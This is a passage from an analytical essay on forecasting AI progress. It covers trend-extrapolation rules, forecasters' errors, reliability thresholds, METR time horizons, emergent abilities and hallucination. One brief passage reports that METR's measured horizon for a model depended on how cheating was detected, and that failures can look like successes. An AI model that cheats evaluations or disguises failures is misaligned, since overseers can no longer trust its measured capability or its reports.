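| 2024, when measured progress sped up | 2 | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up again | 1 | 50% | 67% | 83% |

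Each row describes a different trend, so the rows contradict each other less than they seem to. If the trend that began in 2024 ended, AI might return to its earlier pace, which was still exponential. A trend can also end by speeding up, as in the last two changes in the table. Alexander describes the rule as predicting when a trend "changes shape", so the 22% is the chance of any such change, not just of AI leveling off.

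Another objection is that people rarely ask about a trend at a random moment. They ask when it has become impressive or seems to be faltering, so its current age could be a poor guide to how much longer it will last.

The rule also fails when something is known about the process. The formula gives a 90-year-old woman an even chance of living to 180. The physicist Carlton Caves made this point in 2000 by offering Gott bets that several elderly dogs would not live to twice their age. Processor clock speeds are a closer parallel to AI. In November 2002 they had been rising for about 23 years, so the rule gave a chance of about 8% that growth would end within two years. Growth did end in that period, and engineers who had studied power use had good reason to expect trouble.

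Alexander accepts that knowledge of the process should take priority over the rule, which he recommends only for someone who treats AI as a complete mystery. Few people know that little, since the cost of computing power alone suggests that scaling can't continue at its present rate much beyond the next few years. The rule is still useful against someone who offers no model of AI progress but is sure that it will stop next year. For a trend that began in 2019, the rule gives about a one-in-eight chance of that happening.

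### How forecasters have done

Over the 18 months to October 2026, people who forecast AI progress mostly underestimated it. Todd compared forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious.

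Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

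Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Todd's median forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, may instead be too high.

Company leaders were the main group to expect too much. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months. The early-flaws argument often comes with a deadline, such as Shumer's six months, and Todd's estimate suggests that such deadlines were too short, but not by many years. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that many readers thought extreme, has been fairly accurate, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

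Many of these errors have the same cause, so they shouldn't count as separate failures. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so forecasts of many different things were too low. If progress had returned to the old trend, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. People who expected a slowdown were therefore wrong once, over 18 months, which isn't enough to show that they usually are.

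Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, so this forecast allowed only a little for the faster recent trend. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and by March Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. In November, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, and one more doubling would bring it only to 80. METR used different tasks in November, so the comparison is rough, but the January forecast may well end up closer than the revised one.

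Extending the recent trend would have worked better than either. If the horizon had kept growing from Claude Opus 4.5 at the rate METR had measured for models since 2023, it would have reached about 33 hours a year later. The slower trend since 2019 would have given about 17 hours, and Ge and colleagues' S-curve would have kept it below three and a half. But the result depends heavily on the period chosen, and the trend since 2024 would have given 83 hours.

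Trend extension would not have predicted METR's finding about Anthropic, and more elaborate models did not predict it either. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a model of how AI speeds up its own development. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) uses METR's figures to calculate that AI now multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. All the group's forecasters now think that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change, so the forecasts depend heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

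Forecasters have done better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

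## When an imperfect tool becomes worth using

AI can improve quickly without much economic effect if it still fails too often to save people time on most jobs. The early-flaws argument assumes that AI is close to being reliable enough to save time. How close it is depends on the job as well as the AI, and particularly on how hard it is to find and fix a mistake.

### The threshold of usefulness

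Suppose a job takes H hours by hand. A person gives it to an AI tool instead and spends c hours checking the result, which is right with probability p. If it is wrong, the person throws it away and does the job by hand. The average time is then

c + (1 − p)·H

The tool saves time if this is less than H, which simplifies to

p > c/H

For a job that takes an hour by hand, a tool starts to save time at a success rate of 10% if checking its output takes 6 minutes, and at 75% if checking takes 45 minutes. A tool that succeeds half the time would cut the average time per job from 60 minutes to 36 in the first case and raise it to 75 in the second.

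When checking is quick, people can also ask the tool to try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a correct result would take c/p on average, or 12 minutes instead of 36. The threshold would still be c/H. But attempts at the same task are far from independent. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and retrying wouldn't help with those.

Checks also miss mistakes. If a fraction m of failures slips through and each one costs D hours, the tool saves time when

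p > 1 − (H − c) / ((1 − m)·H + m·D)

If a fifth of failures in the one-hour job slip past the 6-minute check and each add ten hours of work, the average failure adds 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 hours. The threshold then rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9/2.8, or about 68%. With a 45-minute check that misses the same share of failures, the threshold is 91%.

In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, because reliability is critical and the output is hard to verify. In the example with the 6-minute check, the threshold reaches 98% if each missed failure leads to about 220 hours of lost work, or five to six weeks.

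The user could also skip the check. This saves 6 minutes on every job, but if each missed failure wastes ten hours, it adds an average of 7.2 hours per failure. Checking is therefore worthwhile until the tool succeeds about 98.6% of the time. At 90%, the average job takes 23 minutes with the check and an hour without it, which is no faster than working by hand. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough for an assistant whose work a person reviews, but not for a system that acts on its own.

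These thresholds range from 10% to 98% for jobs that all take an hour, so no single threshold applies to a technology across all tasks. A model that succeeds 70% of the time is worth using on some of these jobs and wastes time on others. A threshold can also fall while the model stays the same. If automated tests cut a programmer's checking time from 45 minutes to 6 without missing any errors, the threshold would drop from 75% to 10%.

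### How small errors add up

A small error rate at each step can make a long task likely to fail. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability qⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
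| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each row adds a "nine" of reliability. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on AI for self-driving cars, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that every further nine takes about the same amount of work. This was a rule of thumb from experience. If it is right, equal amounts of work have unequal effects. On a 100-step task, going from 90% to 99% reliability per step raises the success rate from almost nothing to 37%. The next nine raises it to 90%, and the one after that to 99%.

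The economist Michael Kremer based a theory of production on the same multiplication in "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" (1993). The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, the value of what a firm makes depends on its workers' success rates multiplied together, so one bad step can spoil everyone else's good work. Suppose a firm replaces one worker in a ten-step process with a tool that gets the step right 90% of the time instead of 99%. If the other nine steps are each 99% reliable, the process's success rate falls by about eight percentage points. If they are each 90% reliable, it falls by three or four. Firms that do everything else well therefore lose the most from an unreliable tool.

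All this assumes that nobody corrects mistakes along the way. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would need 2.7 attempts on average to get through 100 steps without an error. If someone checked its work after every ten steps and had it redo any ten that contained an error, it would need only about 11% more work than a perfect agent, but the work would have to be checked at least ten times instead of once.

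Steps can also get harder when they are part of a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next step. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task went on to step 48. The success rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps fell by about 32 percentage points when the task went on to step 96. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

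When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly the level for short tasks. Checking partway through may therefore help more than we would expect from multiplying the success rates of individual steps. However, these were small models doing artificial arithmetic, and somebody has to supply the correct answer.

### Ord's constant failure rate

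Real work rarely comes in equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. In this model, an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. The chance of completing a task of length t then falls like radioactive decay:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here T50 is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate p is

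T50 · ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50%, this gives about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

In this model, each additional nine of reliability requires an agent to have a horizon about ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings. Ord used METR's original doubling time of seven months and got about two years per nine. With the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, each nine would take one year. This resembles Karpathy's rule, except that AI companies use far more money and computing power each year than the year before.

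As evidence for a constant failure rate, Ord pointed out that this model was simpler than METR's own curve and fitted METR's results about as well. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was about 0.25 times the 50% horizon, fairly close to the 0.32 that a constant failure rate implies.

### A test on Claude Opus 4.6

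The constant-rate model fits Claude Opus 4.6 much less well. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes (METR, 2026). The table compares the constant-rate model with METR's fitted curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, so the 99% figure for its curve comes from extending its formula.

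| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

At 80%, the constant-rate prediction is more than three times too long. It also lies outside the 95% confidence interval for the 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives as 27 to 170 minutes. But the prediction depends on the 50% horizon, which is also uncertain. If the 50% horizon were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the prediction would be 1 hour 42 minutes, inside the range for the 80% horizon. So the results from this one model can't refute Ord's idea.

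*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats the length of a task like the strength of an opponent in chess. The simplest version of this model predicts that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. That is almost exactly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for Opus 4.6 it gives an 80% horizon of three hours, which is still much too long.

Part of the misfit comes from METR's method. METR reads both horizons off one curve with two adjustable numbers, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. The curve must also approach 100% success on very short tasks, so when a model unexpectedly fails a few of them, the whole curve flattens, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. To test this, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was better, and its 80% horizon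 rose to over two hours. A constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 54 minutes from the 9-hour figure, so most of the gap disappears.

Differences between tasks could explain some of it too. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but its overall success rate drops to 80% at about 44 minutes and to 50% at 4.9 hours. The ratio of those times is 0.15, less than half of what a single constant rate would give.

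### Whether agents fail less as they go on

Another possible explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale. If κ = 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for people. Ord had noted in his original paper that people did unexpectedly well on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would imply 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%.

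In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant hazard rate, mainly because Hamilton's results put κ below 1 for every AI model. If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower κ does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones.

But tasks of differing difficulty would also produce a κ below 1, as in the example with two half-lives. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved a general version in November 2026. METR's curve could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates whenever its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.6 the ratio is about a tenth.

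Zhao then looked at how often repeated attempts at the same task had the same outcome, which gives some information about how much tasks differ. Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task, and for several leading models the results suggested that they rise. But the analysis assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, which Zhao's own arithmetic experiments contradict. If an agent has worked for an hour without a mistake, we still can't tell from these data whether it is less likely to make one in the second hour.

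The disagreement matters most for work that needs very high reliability. Ord calculates that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the figure from METR's curve, and both curves fit the data about equally well. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, but its collection has only 228 in total. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every measured 99% horizon would be zero.

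### Measuring reliability directly

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested reliability separately from average success. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the models how confident they were.

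On the combined score, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months. It rose moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

The combined score can understate practical progress, though. One component, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. A model that fails every time gets a perfect 1. A model that improves from 10% to 90% on every task scores 0.64 both before and after, although it has gone from nearly useless to useful for many jobs. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of average success, so agents can become more useful while the score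 stays flat. The results also come from only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each.

Their findings on confidence are more directly relevant to how much checking users have to do. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But on the general tasks, they had not become noticeably better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some of the newest were worse. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user still has to check everything. If it could identify the doubtful tenth of its answers, the user could check only those.

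### Why use can rise suddenly

For any one kind of job, a small improvement can turn a useless tool into a useful one. Suppose the job with the 68% threshold has 100 steps. If the tool's success rate per step rises from 99.5% to 99.7%, its success rate on the whole job goes from 61% to 74%. A firm with thousands of such jobs would have good reason to avoid the tool before the improvement and to use it for all of them afterwards.

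Other jobs cross their thresholds at different times. The next table uses the constant-rate model and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. In the table, every job takes an hour by hand, and imperfect checks miss a fifth of mistakes.

| Checking time and cost of each missed failure | Threshold | 50% horizon needed | Months after the first job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes, none missed | 10% | 18 minutes | 0 |
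| 6 minutes, 10 hours | 68% | 1 hour 47 minutes | 9 |
| 45 minutes, none missed | 75% | 2 hours 25 minutes | 11 |
| 45 minutes, 10 hours | 91% | 7 hours 25 minutes | 17 |
| 6 minutes, 220 hours | 98% | 34 hours | 25 |

Total use jumps only if many jobs have similar thresholds. If the thresholds are spread out, as they are here, total use grows gradually even though each job switches abruptly. American surveys show gradual growth in the use of AI at work, which fits this pattern but would also fit people being slow to notice that a tool has become good enough. The switches could be more spread out than the table suggests. With a success curve as flat as METR's for Opus 4.6, the last job would switch more than four years after the first, rather than two.

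Checking may also get harder as models improve. METR warns that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. Some failures can also look like successes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

The same arithmetic roughly tests Shumer's claim that if AI "kind of works" on a task today, it will do the task almost perfectly in six months. Suppose AI succeeds half the time now. With a constant failure rate and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, it would succeed 80% of the time after six months and reach 99% after about 22 months. With the flatter curve, it would reach only 67% after six months. An 80% success rate is enough for the first three jobs in the table but not for the last two.

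## What partly correct outputs predict

The test of Shumer's six-month claim started from a known success rate of 50%. People often have much less evidence, such as a program that almost runs or a report with two invented facts. The early-flaws argument is that outputs like these mean good ones are close. That is sometimes true, depending on what is wrong with the outputs.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

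Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35%. On a test of 50 questions, a model with 50% or 60% accuracy per token would most likely score zero. Steady improvement in accuracy per token would look like a long period of failure followed by a sudden jump.

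*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of such jumps. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Sums with four or five digits required 175 billion parameters. If these jumps were real, repeated failures couldn't show how many generations of models away success was.

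"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes an example of why failure shouldn't be treated as permanent. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and three times as many parameters.

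Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps in models' abilities came from the scoring. They counted the wrong tokens in each of GPT-3's arithmetic answers, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. On this measure, performance improved gradually with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on the original all-or-nothing score. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other requiring the model to rank the correct option first.

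Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. They doubted that this fully explained the jumps, because some occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose a category.

A score that gives partial credit also doesn't help someone who needs the whole answer. A bookkeeper can't use a total of 8,185 when the right one is 3,185, although three of the four digits match. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They also found that on two multiple-choice tests, the jump in performance remained when they measured the probability a model gave to the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports the same for this probability and for one other continuous score.

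Another explanation is luck in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They then tested the models on adding longer numbers than any seen in training. Models of the same size split into those that had learned to do this and those that had not, even when the researchers used a continuous score. The share that had learned the skill rose gradually with model size, but a company that trains one model of each size would see only a sudden jump.

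Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness within training. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, though earlier on average in larger models. It appeared when a model learned which earlier tokens to use. Copying that attention pattern into a version of the model saved just beforehand gave that version most of the ability.

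So scoring explains many of the jumps but not all of them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. A half-right answer will probably improve steadily if the model has every skill it needs but uses each a little unreliably. If the model lacks a skill altogether, the parts it gets right may give no indication of when it will learn the rest.

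### Forecasts from rare successes

If a score of zero can hide small gains, more attempts should reveal them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let models retry each problem until they had solved it once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts. This allowed them to measure success rates of around one in 100,000. They expected the success rate P to depend on the number of parameters N as

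P = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where c and α are constants for each task. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and α is 0.5. A model ten times as large would succeed 2.6% of the time, and one a hundred times as large 32% of the time. If α were 0.25, the model a hundred times as large would manage only 2.6%. One rare success therefore isn't enough for a forecast. To estimate α, you need success rates from at least two models.

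Hu and colleagues fitted this law to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict how a model with 2.4 billion would do. They trained two series of models on different data.

| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Programming, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
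| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The first result is very close, but the other three suggest that luck played a part. The predicted model was also only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one in the fit, and it still failed about 94% of the time at programming. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method would predict the step from 6% to 90%.

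The law failed more seriously on eight tests of whether models could pick up strange patterns from a few examples. On five of them, success rose faster than the law predicts. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a growing model can develop a second, better way of doing a task, so early successes from the first way would be a poor guide to later performance. They call their own test of this idea superficial.

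Repeated attempts can also show what a single model can almost do. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved none of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, on a single attempt, but solved 53% of them within 256 attempts. Some of those successes may have been luck, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23% of them. A rare success is much better evidence of ability on tasks that are almost impossible to pass by guessing, such as writing a long program.

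Two models with the same average success rate on a test can differ in how close they are to solving the rest of it. If both average 10%, one might solve every problem a tenth of the time, while the other always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the others. With 50 attempts at each problem, the first would solve more than 99% of the test and the second would still solve 10%. The first model also has much more to gain from reinforcement learning, which needs some correct results to reward.

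*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found this kind of gain on factual questions. After reinforcement learning, models gave far more correct answers within a few attempts, but their lead over the versions without it narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The training mostly made rare successes common and added few new facts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore recommends quoting the single-attempt score for claims about reliability and pass@k, which counts a success in any of k attempts, for claims about what a model can reach.

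A lack of rare successes doesn't rule out later success, though. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the opposite result for one category of agent tasks. The trained model scored 33.5% on a single attempt, against 36.3% for the original model, but did four percentage points better than the original when each had 64 attempts. It had learned to solve some problems that the original model couldn't.

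*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used rare events to predict how often models would do harmful things, such as helping with dangerous chemistry. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested. But they covered the same model's behavior over more queries, which is easier to predict than the behavior of a model that doesn't exist yet.

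### Forecasts before any success

When no model can do a task, researchers have no successes to extrapolate from. Snell and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning weak models, giving them extra training on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at an earlier stage than ordinary ones, and more examples moved that point earlier still. The team used the size of the shift to estimate when ordinary models would begin to succeed.

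The researchers tried this on four tests, and in the best cases it worked with models that had used a quarter of the training compute needed to pass. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so that would give a year's warning. However, larger models had already passed all four tests, so the researchers were predicting something that had already happened.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random seeds, and recorded when each one learned to copy repeated sequences. A particular internal component always formed first, earlier by about 15% of the training run, and the time it formed had a correlation of 0.977 with the time the model learned to copy. The models also had a partial ability to copy before the jump in copying ability, but its correlation with the time of the jump was −0.03, so the partly correct outputs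 did not help predict when the correct ones would come.

The internal component could also mislead. Howe made an artificial language in which the component was useful for something other than copying, then trained ten models that could not learn to copy. The component formed in all ten. A more elaborate rule that also used the models' behaviour avoided these false alarms. Results from such small models may not apply to large ones, but they show that one cannot necessarily predict from a half-developed skill when the full skill will arrive.

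Ordinary forecasts of test scores have a mixed record. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, fluctuated, jumped or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also change with details of the experiment. For example, scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another.

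Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because one has to forecast the probability that models will give to the wrong answers as well as the right one. On a set of science questions, the probability that models gave to the right answer was closely correlated with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to those of the other options, the correlation was close for only 40% of the questions.

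### Low scores in log-odds

Progress at the bottom of a test looks smaller than it is when measured in percentage points. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, steady gains in capability add the same amount to the log-odds each year, whatever the score.

A rise from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04. Multiplying the odds by the same amount from 10% gives 18.5%, so a two-point rise from 2% is equivalent to an 8.5-point rise from 10%. Todd says some forecasts were too cautious because they overlooked this. Todd puts the equivalent rise at 10% to 20%, which treats each doubling of the score as an equal step. That is close enough for low scores, but it can't work above 50%, where doubling would give a score over 100%.

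Two very hard tests show how quickly low scores can rise. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, the best model scored 8% in the January 2025 paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced the test. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its November 2026 announcement of the model.

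| Test | First score | Later score | Odds multiplied by | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% | 97.6% after 14 months | about 770 | 1.5 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 74.2% after 22 months | 33 | 4.4 months |

The first scores suggested that models would master Humanity's Last Exam before Tier 4. At a steady rate, their scores on the exam would have reached only about 45% after 14 months, by which time they had nearly finished Tier 4. A low score shows that some success is possible, but measuring the rate of progress requires a second score some months later.

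These growth rates are rough. Tier 4 had about 50 problems, so 5% meant two or three correct answers, and one more or one fewer would have changed the starting odds by about half. Epoch AI also revised the problems before the later score. Claude Fable 5.2 used tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which probably raised its score. The calculation assumes that a perfect score is possible. If mistakes in the official answers limited even a perfect model to 85%, the odds of correctly answering a question without such a mistake would have risen 66-fold instead of 33-fold.

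A test's difficulty is also hard to judge while every model is failing it. In December 2025, Epoch AI ranked Tier 4 among the hardest benchmarks but warned that it had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because most models' scores on them were still on the flat lower part of the curve.

### Errors that more capability may not remove

Two mistakes can look equally silly even though one is much easier to fix. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They also asked for Kalai's birthday, telling the model to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model that reasons can avoid the first mistake by spelling the word out and counting the Ds, but reasoning can't supply a birthday that the model never learned.

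"Hallucination" is the usual name for a confident, plausible falsehood like those birthdays. Kalai and colleagues trace it to two causes. The first is statistical. To produce only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true ones from false ones, and arbitrary facts follow no pattern that would help. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A larger collection of text won't necessarily reduce that share, because it will repeat some of those birthdays but also add new ones that appear only once.

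The other cause is how tests are marked. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. If tests deducted w points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above w/(1 + w), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, published an example alongside the paper. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, its o4-mini model got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right but only 26% wrong, about a third as many errors, because it declined to answer the other 52%. False statements can therefore become much rarer without any increase in correct answers, and they may remain common even if correct answers increase.

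The hard part is getting a model to decline when its answer would be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found a lack of progress in telling right answers from wrong ones on general research tasks. This gives little support to the view that hallucination is an early flaw that will soon disappear.

Some critics go further and argue that such errors follow from how language models work. Some mathematical results support them. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

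But these proofs describe a trade-off between avoiding hallucinations and answering questions, and users may be happy with fewer answers. A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, and one that declines only when it is unsure could still be very useful. Some of the theory also uses a strange definition of error. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an influential framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as a statement in the body of documents the training text comes from. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it made a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

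Looking things up helps too, because a model that has found a birthday on a reliable page no longer has to guess it, although Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search for information. The critics are probably right that errors will never disappear, but that would be a decisive objection only for work where no error is acceptable and nobody can check the output.

Long-form writing, which Mollick found was still bad after 30 months of rapid progress elsewhere, has a different problem, which is that it takes a long time to judge. A computer can mark 256 attempts at a competition problem in seconds, but a person reading 256 novels at eight hours each would need about a year of full-time work to find out whether any was good. Rare successes are therefore hard to find and hard to use in training. A novel can also fail through repetition or a plot that goes nowhere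 even if every page is well written, so a good page doesn't count as a rare success.

### Which signs are informative

Errors alone are almost no evidence of how soon a tool will improve, because both tools that are about to become reliable and tools that never will make them. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will do a certain job reliably within two years should stay at 30% after seeing it make mistakes, if they would expect mistakes either way.

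A complete success, even a rare one, is stronger evidence than a partly correct output that AI will soon master a job. If AI occasionally succeeds at 80% of the jobs it will soon master and 20% of the jobs it won't, seeing one such success should raise your estimate that it will soon master that job from 30% to 63%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones probably vary a lot between kinds of work. Success on a task that is easy to guess should count for much less.

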